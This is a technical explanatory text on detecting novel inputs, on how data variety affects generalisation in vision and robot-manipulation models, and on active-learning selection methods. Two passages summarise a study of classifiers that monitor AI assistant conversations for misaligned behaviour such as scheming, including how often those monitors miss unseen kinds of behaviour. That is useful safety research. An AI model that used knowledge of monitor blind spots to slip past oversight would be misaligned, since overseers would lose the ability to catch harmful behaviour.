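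Detectors that rely on confidence can also mistake an ambiguous familiar input for a new one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right, and classifiers are much less confident about them. Li, Lu and colleagues found that confidence distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models and three sets of new images, the detector based on the highest probability missed an average of 66.5% of new images when it was set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones.

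They found the same thing in language. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. Detectors based on its outputs missed at least 95% of pairs written about image captions, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. This may be a harsh test, though, because the new pairs involve the same task and the same possible answers. If a model answers them correctly, it arguably doesn't need to flag them.

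### Whether a more accurate classifier is a better detector

Some earlier results suggest that ordinary training also improves detection. In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were better at detecting inputs from unknown classes. Galil and colleagues found a similar correlation in 2023 across many pre-trained networks. Adding familiar data usually raises accuracy, so it might improve detection too.

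Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, point out that these studies compared networks of different designs and sizes, so something other than accuracy could explain the correlation. They tested 56 networks that all used the ResNet-50 design and were trained on ImageNet, but with different training methods. They combined each network with 21 detectors and tested them on eight sets of new images, ranging from natural photographs of unfamiliar categories to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

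Detection of new inputs improved as networks' accuracy rose to 76.19%, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained in the original way, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below this baseline and −0.082 above it. The rise depends heavily on networks trained to resist deliberately altered images, which lowers their accuracy on ordinary ones. The decline is so weak that it is better evidence that higher accuracy doesn't reliably help detection than that it generally harms it. Some detectors got clearly worse above the baseline, while others hardly changed.

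Krumpl and colleagues attribute much of the decline to methods that raise accuracy by blending training images together. These methods compress the representations and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and new inputs overlap more. Detectors designed around the original ResNet-50 then often work poorly. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either alone.

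They also separated the familiar images that each network labelled correctly from those it mislabelled. The detector based on the highest probability had an AUROC of 90.7% when it compared new images with correctly labelled familiar ones, but only 67.7% with mislabelled ones. Higher accuracy can therefore improve detection simply by reducing the number of mislabelled familiar images. If those two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from about 85.2% to 86.1%. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of about 89.7% in both comparisons, so better accuracy would not help it in this way.

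All 56 networks were trained on the same dataset, so the study doesn't measure the effect of more data, but it does show that a developer can't assume a more accurate network is better at detecting new inputs. Krumpl and colleagues also cite later work by Wang and colleagues that found a negative correlation on large-scale tests. They suggest that the results conflict because detection first improves and then worsens as accuracy increases, and the studies cover different parts of that range.

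Large-scale pre-training is a stronger counterexample because it does improve detection. Fort and colleagues reported such gains in 2021, and Li, Lu and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally helps. In their 2025 tests on ImageNet-OOD, the miss rate of the highest-probability detector was 83% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 56% for the largest DINOv2 model, trained on an internet-scale collection. This improvement is slow relative to the increase in scale. Even with the DINOv2 representation, the linear classifier trained on both familiar and new images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

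Pre-training of this kind also adds variety, and the "new" images may not be new to the model. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a sudden jump in detection among some that had pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, although their accuracy on familiar images barely differed. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from that larger collection, so these networks had already learned from the supposedly unfamiliar categories, just as models trained on web-scale collections have already learned from drawings. The gain is useful in practice, but more photographs of the original thousand categories would not necessarily produce it.

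### Better density models that detect worse

A density model seems better suited to the task because it estimates where familiar inputs lie. More familiar data should improve that estimate, but Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a better estimate may still make a worse detector. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best density model of the familiar inputs has mean 0, so it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, even though new inputs are mostly positive.

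The accurate model has an AUROC of about 0.855. Moving its mean to −1 makes it describe the familiar inputs less accurately but raises the AUROC to about 0.919, because familiar inputs on the left cause fewer false alarms. Moving the mean further left raises the AUROC toward a limit of about 0.921.

This trick works only if someone knows which side the new inputs lie on. If they were centred on −2 instead, the model with mean −1 would do no better than chance, while the accurate one would still have an AUROC of 0.855. The example therefore shows that the most accurate density model isn't always the best detector of a particular kind of novelty, but it gives a developer who doesn't know what to expect no reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

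The experiments with images are harder to dismiss. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted a density model to a network's representations of ImageNet photographs, then worsened the fit in steps by replacing the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As the fit got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. Detection was poor for the models that fitted the faces worst, but it also declined among those that fitted them best.

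A density model can be poor at detecting new inputs partly because it has to represent every detail of the familiar ones, whether or not it matters for novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine a training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. An accurate model of the breeds would make any one dog breed a hundred times less likely than any one cat breed. Every dog would then look much more unusual than every cat, which doesn't help detect a new animal such as a horse.

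A generative model may also handle unfamiliar inputs too well to flag them. The Diffusion Transformer generates images by gradually removing noise, and its error in doing so can serve as a novelty score. A version trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy photographs of textures from a collection it had not been trained on, so the score failed badly at detecting them. The score did reasonably well at detecting pictures of plants and animals.

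These experiments changed the model and kept the familiar data fixed, so they are indirect evidence about larger training sets. They show that a better fit to familiar inputs, which more data would provide, doesn't guarantee better detection of new ones.

### Uncertainty that shrinks where there are no data

In a Gaussian process, most of the variance at a distant point remains however many times we measure at a familiar one. We might therefore expect more data on steel forks to reduce epistemic uncertainty about them but leave it high for the wooden fork, which would sharpen the contrast.

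Li, Lu and colleagues found the opposite in a small experiment. They took the representations from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, using an approximate Bayesian method to estimate the uncertainty in the layer's parameters. As they added training examples, this uncertainty shrank and the model got worse at detecting new inputs, approaching the performance of an ordinary final layer with a single value for each parameter.

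The two results differ because in a Gaussian process the value at a distant point can vary largely on its own, whereas a linear layer has a fixed number of parameters that determine its output everywhere. Suppose we fit a straight line to noisy measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a noise variance of 0.25, and use it to predict the value at 10. With 100 measurements, the prediction has a standard deviation of about 1.6. With a million, this falls to about 0.016, although none of the measurements are near 10. If the true relationship curves after 1, the prediction will be wrong even though its standard deviation is small.

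Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty measures something other than whether an input is new. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the uncertainty about a model's adjustable numbers would disappear, but new inputs would still exist. This argument holds when familiar data determines every adjustable number that matters, as with the straight line, but not for the Gaussian process. A large network may lie somewhere between the two.

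An ensemble of networks could stay uncertain about the wooden fork, however many steel forks and wooden spoons it trained on, if some of them had learned to judge by shape and others by colour. But networks with the same design and training data often learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. For example, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to flag harmful conversations between people and AI assistants, then tested them on seven kinds of bad behaviour absent from training. At a 1% false alarm rate, a single classifier caught 38.8% of the bad conversations on average, and an ensemble of five caught 37.1%. The five classifiers' outputs were highly correlated, so they disagreed little.

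### Training on examples of unusual inputs

If familiar data doesn't show which differences matter, developers can add examples of other things. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on familiar examples with their usual labels and on outliers for which it should have no preference among the labels. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{outlier}}, \qquad L_{\text{outlier}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

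K is the number of labels, $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives label k for an outlier, and α sets how much the outliers count. With three labels, $L_{\text{outlier}}$ is about 1.10 if each has a probability of one third, and about 3.08 if the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Training on whisks and ladles in this way would teach the cutlery recogniser to give all its labels similar probabilities for them, in the hope that it would do the same for other unfamiliar objects.

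Outlier exposure can greatly improve detection. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) compared detectors for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, on six sets of new images that included house numbers, textures and scenes. With 5% of familiar images wrongly flagged as new, a detector based on the model's highest class probability missed 80.3% of the new images without outlier exposure and 19.5% with it. Accuracy on the familiar images hardly changed.

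Yao and colleagues then varied the number and the diversity of the outliers separately. The full set had about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in a thousand categories. Detection stayed fairly stable when they cut the set in steps to a tenth of its size but kept all the categories. They then held the size at a tenth and reduced the number of categories from a thousand to a hundred. Each remaining category had about 1,280 photographs instead of 128, but every method they tested did clearly worse.

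The sets in the second comparison were the same size, so the result is good evidence that diversity mattered more than volume there. But the result concerns the outliers, not the familiar examples. A broader selection of outliers is also more likely to include something that resembles the test images, so the result doesn't show that diversity would help with inputs unlike any of the outliers.

Many detectors can fit a narrow set of outliers, as with judging cutlery by shape or colour. Adding new kinds of outlier rules out some of the bad detectors, while adding more of the old kinds mostly doesn't. Yao and colleagues prove that a broader range of outliers can't raise an upper bound on the detector's error, provided that training fits the outliers well. Like the bound for mixtures of training sources, this doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls.

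They also blended pairs of outliers into new images to add variety, giving more weight to whichever one the model still rated as more familiar. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the miss rate of a related method from 16.3% to 8.5%. Adding random noise to the outliers or masking small parts of them did not help. Those changes leave the subject of the image the same.

On a larger problem, the gains were smaller and depended on the test images. Yao and colleagues treated 200 ImageNet categories as familiar and the other 800 as outliers. Outlier exposure reduced the miss rate from 70.4% to 59.1% for new images similar to the familiar ones, but not for very different images, where the rate went from 54.5% to 55.0%.

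An experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues shows the same dependence. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and added a label for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network gave bottles and cans this label because they resemble cups. It had trouble doing the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

Outlier exposure can also make a model less accurate on new inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. Training with outliers improved the detection of most unfamiliar categories but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on changed images of familiar ones, such as blurred photographs or pictures from another collection. Accuracy on ordinary familiar images also fell, unlike in the experiments of Yao and colleagues, so the drop probably depends on which outliers are used and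 how heavily they are weighted in training. A recogniser trained to give low confidence to odd-looking utensils may also give low confidence to the wooden fork, even if it would otherwise have labelled it correctly.

Feng and colleagues compared a classifier trained on six kinds of misaligned behaviour together with separate classifiers trained on one kind each. The combined classifier was much better at catching some unseen kinds, such as scheming, but for most kinds the combined training made little difference.

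Feng and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a language absent from the detector's training data. A classifier combined with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, although it flagged only 1% of familiar harmless conversations at the same threshold. They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, which came from a collection of about 85,000. The false-alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught as many harmful conversations as before.

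## Collecting across more places, objects and conditions

Twenty Swahili conversations were enough to correct that detector because its developers knew what was missing. Before a model is in use, developers can look for such gaps by listing every factor that might differ from one use to the next. For the cutlery recogniser, these could include the fork's material, its number of tines, the background, the lighting and the camera angle. Collecting by factors means deciding how many values of each factor to cover and how many examples to collect for each value.

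Visiting every combination soon becomes impractical, because N factors with k values each have $k^N$ combinations. Five factors with four values each have 1,024. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared plans that cover fewer combinations when collecting demonstrations for a robot to imitate. The "L" plan changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their base values, which takes only 16 settings in this example. The "stair" plan also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so its 16 settings are more varied. The "diagonal" plan changes every factor at once and needs only four settings, but each table height occurs with only one table texture, like the digits that came in only one colour.

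In simulation, all three plans generally did better than random combinations with the same number of demonstrations. The real-robot tests used a policy, a trained model that turns camera images into movements. A policy trained on a plan of this kind succeeded in 59 of 90 settings with unseen combinations, while one trained on the same number of demonstrations from the base setting alone succeeded in 22. The varied demonstrations weren't enough by themselves, as the policy succeeded in only 28 settings when an earlier, broader robot dataset was left out of training. In entirely new environments, the best policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without the earlier dataset and 2.5% without the variation.

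### Thirty-two kitchens or eight

Gao and colleagues tested which combinations to collect, but not how many examples to collect of each. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, varied the number of places and the number of demonstrations separately. People recorded over 40,000 demonstrations in ordinary rooms, using a hand-held gripper with a camera. The researchers trained policies on these demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Every trial used an environment or an object absent from training.

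Most of the experiments involved two tasks, pouring from a capped bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, each with its own object. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs, using all or only some of the demonstrations from each. They tested each policy 40 times across eight new environments, with two new objects in each. A tester scored every step of the task without knowing which policy was running, and the researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 was perfect.

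The shortfall from a perfect score S fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs P:

$$1 - S \approx \beta P^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

A line fitted to the published scores implies that each doubling of the number of pairs removes about 33% of the remaining shortfall in pouring and about 38% in placing the mouse. The same kind of line also fit the scores when only the objects or only the environments varied. New objects were easier than new environments. Training on eight objects in a familiar room gave a score of about 0.8 on new objects, while training in eight rooms with a familiar object gave scores of 0.69 and 0.60 on the two tasks in new rooms. Each fit rests on six points, so extrapolating far is risky. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they tested.

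By contrast, adding demonstrations for a fixed set of pairs raised the score quickly at first, but the score levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair (about 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32).

Suppose a team can afford 1,600 demonstrations. It could take 200 at each of 8 pairs or 50 at each of 32. In the narrow plan, the score levels off after the first 400, and the other 1,200 add very little. In the broad plan, all 1,600 still contribute. Lin and colleagues never took 200 demonstrations at one pair, but their raw scores allow an exact comparison at a smaller total, about 900 per task:

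| Pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 113 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | about 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 | about 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

These scores can also be used to test the moderate version of the claim. Because the larger training sets always contained the smaller ones, we can compare two ways of enlarging the same set to the same size. With about 225 demonstrations from 8 pairs, the policies scored 0.69 on pouring and 0.62 on the mouse task. Adding about 680 more from the same 8 pairs gave scores of 0.63 and 0.56, while adding the same number from 24 other pairs gave 0.84 and 0.87. None of the added environments was used for testing, so the improvement came from variety in general rather than from training in the test environments. The small drops with more demonstrations from the same pairs may be chance, since each score comes from only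 40 trials.

Setting up in a new place also takes time. If it takes as long as s demonstrations, visiting P places and collecting K demonstrations at each takes as long as P(s + K) demonstrations. With s at 20, the plan with 32 pairs takes as long as 2,240 demonstrations and the plan with 8 takes as long as 1,760. In the time the smaller plan takes, the team could visit 25 places and collect 50 demonstrations at each, which is probably much better than staying in 8.

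Lin and colleagues found that using several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments but hardly at all when there were sixteen. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) restates figures from their study in which a single environment with one object gave a pouring score of 0.14, sixteen environments with one object each gave 0.74, and sixteen with four objects each gave 0.73.

Lin and colleagues tested their recipe of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Success rates in new environments averaged 87.5% and 90%, close to the 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. Rates in individual environments can be much lower than these averages, and the pouring policy succeeded only 40% of the time in one of the eight test environments.

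### What the thirty-two kitchens were added to

Success with so few places depended on DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on a much broader collection of images. The policies used it to process camera images, and the researchers trained it further on the demonstrations. The pouring score was 0.90 with this set-up, 0.03 when a network of the same design started from scratch, and zero when they used DINOv2 without further training. Smaller versions of DINOv2 scored 0.66 and 0.81. The policies therefore needed both the broad image collection and the robot demonstrations, and 32 kitchens would have been far too few to train the vision network from scratch.

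Each policy also performed a single task with a single category of object, so the pouring policy can handle an unfamiliar bottle in an unfamiliar room but can't fold a towel. Lin and colleagues didn't test generalisation to new tasks, which they believe would require data from thousands of tasks. They also used only one learning method, and expect more dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

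Later work mostly agrees that variety helps. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread a fixed total of 1,000 demonstrations of a cup-stacking task across 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds, even though using 1,000 worlds left only one demonstration in each. When the set of worlds was fixed, success rose at first as demonstrations were added, then levelled off.

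*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies and likewise found that a wider range of objects reduced the number of demonstrations needed for each. It disputes the power law because the gains shrank as the score approached its maximum. The disagreement is partly about presentation, since Lin and colleagues fitted the law to the gap between the score and its maximum of 1, and that gap can approach zero without the score passing 1. Both accounts suggest that additional objects help less as the number of objects grows.

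The experiments in *π0.5* (2025) are closer to everyday use. A model controls wheeled, two-armed robots as they put dishes in a sink, pack a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. Versions of the model trained on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, and each used the same number of distinct samples. Performance in homes absent from training generally improved with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

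That match depended on the other training data, which included recordings from other kinds of robot and images from the web. Without that data, the model trained on 104 locations and the one trained on the test homes both did much worse, so even examples from the test homes were not enough by themselves. The other data also included fixed robot arms in a variety of homes, so the version trained on 3 locations had data from more than 3 places.

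### Variety of the right kind

Variety in one factor doesn't necessarily help with another. As training covered more locations, *π0.5* improved faster on new objects from known categories than on objects from unseen categories. Removing web data from the training mix clearly reduced performance on the unseen categories but made no significant difference to the household tasks overall.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested variety in scenes and variety in objects separately. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. On unseen objects, both methods did worse than the policy they started from, although one recovered as the number of scenes grew. When the number of training tasks was fixed at eight, varying the scenes was better by 6.6 points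 on unseen scenes, and varying the objects was better by 9.4 points on unseen objects. For the cutlery recogniser, photographs of the same steel forks in a hundred kitchens would help with new kitchens but might not help much with a wooden fork.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared kinds of variety in pre-training data, using three equal-sized sets drawn from over a million robot recordings. One set came from a tenth of the scenes, another from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the tests, and the last was a random tenth of the recordings from every task. Models pre-trained on these sets, then trained further on the same examples of four test tasks, had average scores of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively. The random set led to the best score even though only 59% of its recordings contained the skills that the test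 tasks required, compared with 71% in the set chosen for relevance.

With new objects and surroundings, the random set scored 0.13 higher than the set with few scenes and 0.08 higher than the set with few tasks. So variety of scenes seems to have mattered more than variety of skills, at least for these four tasks.

Shi and colleagues also found that more data helps when it stays varied. With recordings drawn from the same wide range of tasks, the average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 recordings to 0.58 with a million. This agrees with the search engine results, where a larger sample from a broad source kept improving performance on new datasets.

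Some variety was harmful. Different people perform the same movement at different speeds, so nearly identical camera images were paired with different target movements. When Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds but kept the different paths, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the gain that 2.5 times as much pre-training data would have given. Differences between examples are useful if the model will encounter them in use or has to learn to ignore them, but differences in demonstrators' speed mostly make the correct output less certain.

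### Deciding how much to spend on each factor

An equal share for every factor wastes effort if the model already handles some of them well. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate how much more data on each factor would help. They start with a dataset in which some demonstrations vary the lighting, others the table height, and so on. For one factor i, they remove its demonstrations and put them back in steps, training and testing a policy at each step. They then fit a curve to the success rates:

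$$\hat{\Phi}_i(n) = 1 - a\,(n + r_i)^{b}, \qquad b < 0$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations that vary factor i, and $r_i$ is the number of other demonstrations. About four values of n are usually enough to fit a and b. Extending the curve by K demonstrations predicts the gain from using the whole budget on that factor, and the team collects more data where the predicted gain is largest. To save work, Zha and colleagues mostly drew one curve for each pair of factors.

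In five simulated tasks with a budget of 100 extra demonstrations, this method gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% for splitting the budget equally across factors. Putting the whole budget into the factor with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%. A low success rate doesn't show how quickly more data would raise it. In one task the factors mattered about equally, and spreading the budget worked better than concentrating it (67.5% compared with 62.0%, with 20 extra demonstrations).

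For each point on a curve, the method requires training another policy and, on a real robot, running 10 to 20 trials. Its predictions also become less accurate for large budgets. As an alternative that avoids these trials, Zha and colleagues measured how similar each test image was to the nearest training image in the policy's representation, and averaged the results. This measure resembles the coverage radius, but uses the average distance instead of the largest. Curves based on it did almost as well as those based on trials, although a team still needs images from the conditions in which it expects to use the policy.

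### More driving conditions, with gains and losses

Adding new conditions can also change how a model handles conditions already in its training data. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe driving conditions by five factors: the type of road, the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. In a simulator built from real recordings, they trained a small driving policy on top of a large pre-trained image model. One version trained only on rural roads on dry summer days with cars. Another added the same roads at night, and a third also added urban roads by day. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash where there is no comparable test. All conditions are in summer unless noted.

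| Test condition | One training condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day, cars (familiar) | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Urban, dry, day, cars | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Urban, dry, day, animals | 63.6 | – | 87.5 |
| Urban, rain, day, cars | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Rural, dry, night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Rural, snow, winter day, cars | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

Mallak and Maalouf emphasise the rise in success from 60.6% to 70.1% on urban roads and the small loss in the familiar condition. The urban gain is notable because the added data, from rural roads at night, included no urban roads. But success fell in seven of the twelve shifted conditions for which both versions have results, and the average went from 90.5% to 90.1%. Success was lower even on rural roads at night when there were animals. Each result rests on about a hundred simulated drives, so differences of a few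 points may be due to chance. Overall, adding the second condition seems to have shifted errors between conditions more than it reduced them.

Adding urban roads helped more. Over the twelve shifted conditions that the first and third versions share, average success rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Nearly all the improvement was on urban roads, and most rural results were slightly lower than with one condition. This fits the robot finding that variety helps most along the factor that varies.

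The driving study also measured the effect of more data from a familiar condition. When the number of recorded summer drives grew from 5 to 14, average success in shifted conditions rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, or 4.8 points. Mallak and Maalouf report a rise of 11.8 points, but that figure compares 5 spring drives with 14 summer drives. None of these policies used a pre-trained image model. With one, a policy trained on the same 14 summer drives averaged between 84.0% and 88.5%, so using a pre-trained model helped far more than adding nine drives.

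### When a little helps and a lot hurts

The losses in familiar conditions have a simple statistical explanation, which De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) give in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Suppose the recogniser will be used only on wooden cutlery, and it separates forks from spoons by a single measurement. It places its threshold midway between the average fork and the average spoon in its training set. The set contains n wooden pieces and m steel ones, with forks and spoons equally common. Measurements of each kind vary with variance σ², and every steel piece measures Δ more than the same piece in wood. The expected squared error of the threshold for wooden cutlery is then

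$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2$$

The variance, which is the error from having too few examples, shrinks with every added piece, whether wood or steel. The bias grows as steel pieces move the threshold away from the right place for wood. The table shows the result for 100 wooden pieces, with σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6.

| Steel pieces added | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
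|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.12 | 2.21 |

Twenty-five steel pieces reduce the error by about 10%, but 1,000 steel pieces more than double it. If Δ were only 0.5, every added steel piece would help. With 1,000 wooden pieces instead of 100, the best number of steel pieces would still be about 20, but they would reduce the error by only about 1%.

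This is another way more familiar data can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs, even when every label is correct. It happens only if the training set includes some target examples for the familiar ones to outweigh. If n is zero, the error falls towards Δ² as steel pieces are added and never rises. The trade-off alone therefore can't explain the rising error on hydrogen compounds, because those training sets contained no hydrogen.

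De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. When the task was to tell upright birds from upright cats, adding slightly rotated images steadily reduced the error. Small numbers of images rotated by 60 or 135 degrees also helped, but the error rose again when there were twenty for every upright image. Sketches had a similar effect on a network classifying photographs. The pattern was most pronounced when there were few target examples. It did not occur when the target was CIFAR-10, where adding similar photographs from ImageNet kept reducing the error, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 images did.

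Pre-training and altering the training images, for instance by cropping or flipping them, reduced the error overall but didn't stop it from rising as off-target images accumulated. Choosing the training settings on target examples didn't stop it either. What worked was giving the two sources different weights, so that training minimises

$$\alpha\, \hat{e}_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat{e}_{\text{other}}$$

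where each $\hat{e}$ is the average training error on one source. In the cutlery example, we can compute a separate threshold from each material and average the two. With 100 wooden and 1,000 steel pieces, the best weight on the wooden ones is about 0.73. The expected squared error is then also about 0.73, compared with 2.21 when every piece counts equally and 1.00 without any steel. In the networks, the best weight was usually close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even quite different images were of some use.

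De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that weighting requires knowing which examples are off-target and having separate target examples on which to choose α, and that developers often lack these. A team that collects by factors can meet the first requirement by recording the place, object and conditions of every example during collection. The second is harder to meet for a model meant to work in any kitchen, because nobody can say in advance which kitchens are the target.

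## Choosing which available examples to add

A team that doesn't know which kitchens its model will be used in may still have many photographs from other kitchens. Suppose it has 100,000 unlabelled photographs of cutlery and can pay for a thousand labels. In active learning, the current model or dataset determines which example people label next. The team usually works in rounds. In each round, it trains a model on the labelled examples, scores every unlabelled one, and sends the highest-scoring batch to people for labels. The obvious baseline is a random batch of the same size, which needs no scoring.

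### Labelling where the model is unsure

Uncertainty sampling selects the examples on which the model's answer is least certain. It uses much the same scores as novelty detectors, and different scores can select different examples. Suppose the recogniser gives one photograph label probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and another 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The first has the lower top probability and the higher entropy, so either score selects it. Margin sampling selects the second, because the gap between its two most likely labels is smaller.

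In the best case, choosing which examples to label greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, considers inputs on a line, with one label below some unknown threshold and the other label above it. A learner can ask for the label of the middle input, then repeat this in whichever half must contain the threshold. If random labelling would take a million labels to reach a given precision, this search takes about 20. But it requires a threshold that separates the labels perfectly. If even the best threshold mislabels 5% of inputs, choosing examples reduces the labels needed for high precision by a factor of only roughly 20, ignoring constants.

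Another method selects examples on which several models disagree. In its purest form, the learner requests a label only if two rules that fit the existing labels would label the example differently. Suppose the existing labels fit both "judge by shape" and "judge by colour". The learner never requests a label for another steel fork, because the two rules agree on it, but it does request one for the first wooden fork. The method fails if every model has learned the same shortcut, as copies of one network often do.

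### Taking the farthest example

Greedy k-centre selection ignores the model's answers and uses only distances. It repeatedly takes the unlabelled example u whose nearest labelled example l is farthest away:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u} \; \min_{l} \; d(u, l)$$

Suppose the only labelled example is at 0, the unlabelled pool contains points at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5, 5.1 and 9, and we can label two of them.

| Labelled examples | Farthest remaining example | Coverage radius |
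|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 0, 5, 9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The method picks 9 and then 5, which cuts the coverage radius from 9 to 0.3. A random choice would rarely do as well, because only two of the 15 possible pairs include both 9 and an example near 5. Ten other pairs leave a radius of about 4, and the three drawn entirely from the cluster near 0 leave it at 8.7 or more.

The greedy choice isn't always the best one. If the example at 0 is labelled, the unlabelled examples are at 5, 8 and 10, and only one more can be labelled, the greedy method picks 10. That leaves a radius of 5, whereas picking 8 would leave a radius of 3. Chilamkur and Hochbaum (2026) note in *Diversity-Based Active Learning* that the greedy radius is never more than twice the smallest possible one.

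Sener and Savarese (2017) applied this method to image networks in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, calling it "core-set selection". They proved a bound on the gap between a network's average loss on the labelled examples and its average loss on the whole pool. Like Climaco and Garcke's bound on the largest error, this bound rises with the coverage radius and assumes smoothness, but it also assumes that the network fits every labelled example perfectly. An extra label therefore improves the bound only if it reduces the radius.

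A later bound weakens this argument against more familiar examples. Chilamkur and Hochbaum cite work by Bodine and Hochbaum that replaces the largest distance with the average one. Once 0, 5 and 9 have labels, labelling 5.1 leaves the radius at 0.3 but lowers the average distance across the pool from 0.12 to 0.10, so a near-duplicate helps slightly under the later bound.

### A group that never gets a label

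Uncertainty sampling misses inputs on which the model is confident and wrong. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) illustrates this with four groups of inputs along a line. If the inputs were cutlery, the recogniser would label everything below a threshold on a single measurement "spoon" and everything above it "fork".

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | Correct label |
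|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Spoon |
| Second | 5% | Fork |
| Third | 5% | Spoon in the lower half, fork in the upper half |
| Fourth | 45% | Fork |

The first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups. The threshold then falls near the middle of the line, inside the third group, and the learner requests the label of the unlabelled piece nearest the threshold. Its later queries also fall in the third group until no unlabelled pieces remain there. The threshold settles in the middle of this group, so the recogniser mislabels the entire second group and has an error of 5%. Moving the threshold below the second group would halve the error, but the learner never requests the labels that would show this.

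If the learner starts with ten randomly chosen labelled examples, the chance that none comes from the second group is about 60%. A thousand would include about fifty from that group. Random selection is wasteful, but it continues to sample from regions where the model is confidently wrong. If the recogniser has learned to judge by colour, the second group could well be the wooden forks.

Dasgupta describes a remedy in which the learner keeps every threshold that fits the labels so far, rather than relying on one. After a few labels from the outer groups, those thresholds still disagree about the second group, so the learner requests labels there. Nobody can list all the rules that a large network could represent. A learner can instead test each new example by training once with each possible label and requesting the true one if both attempts fit, but this takes a lot of computation for anything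 large.

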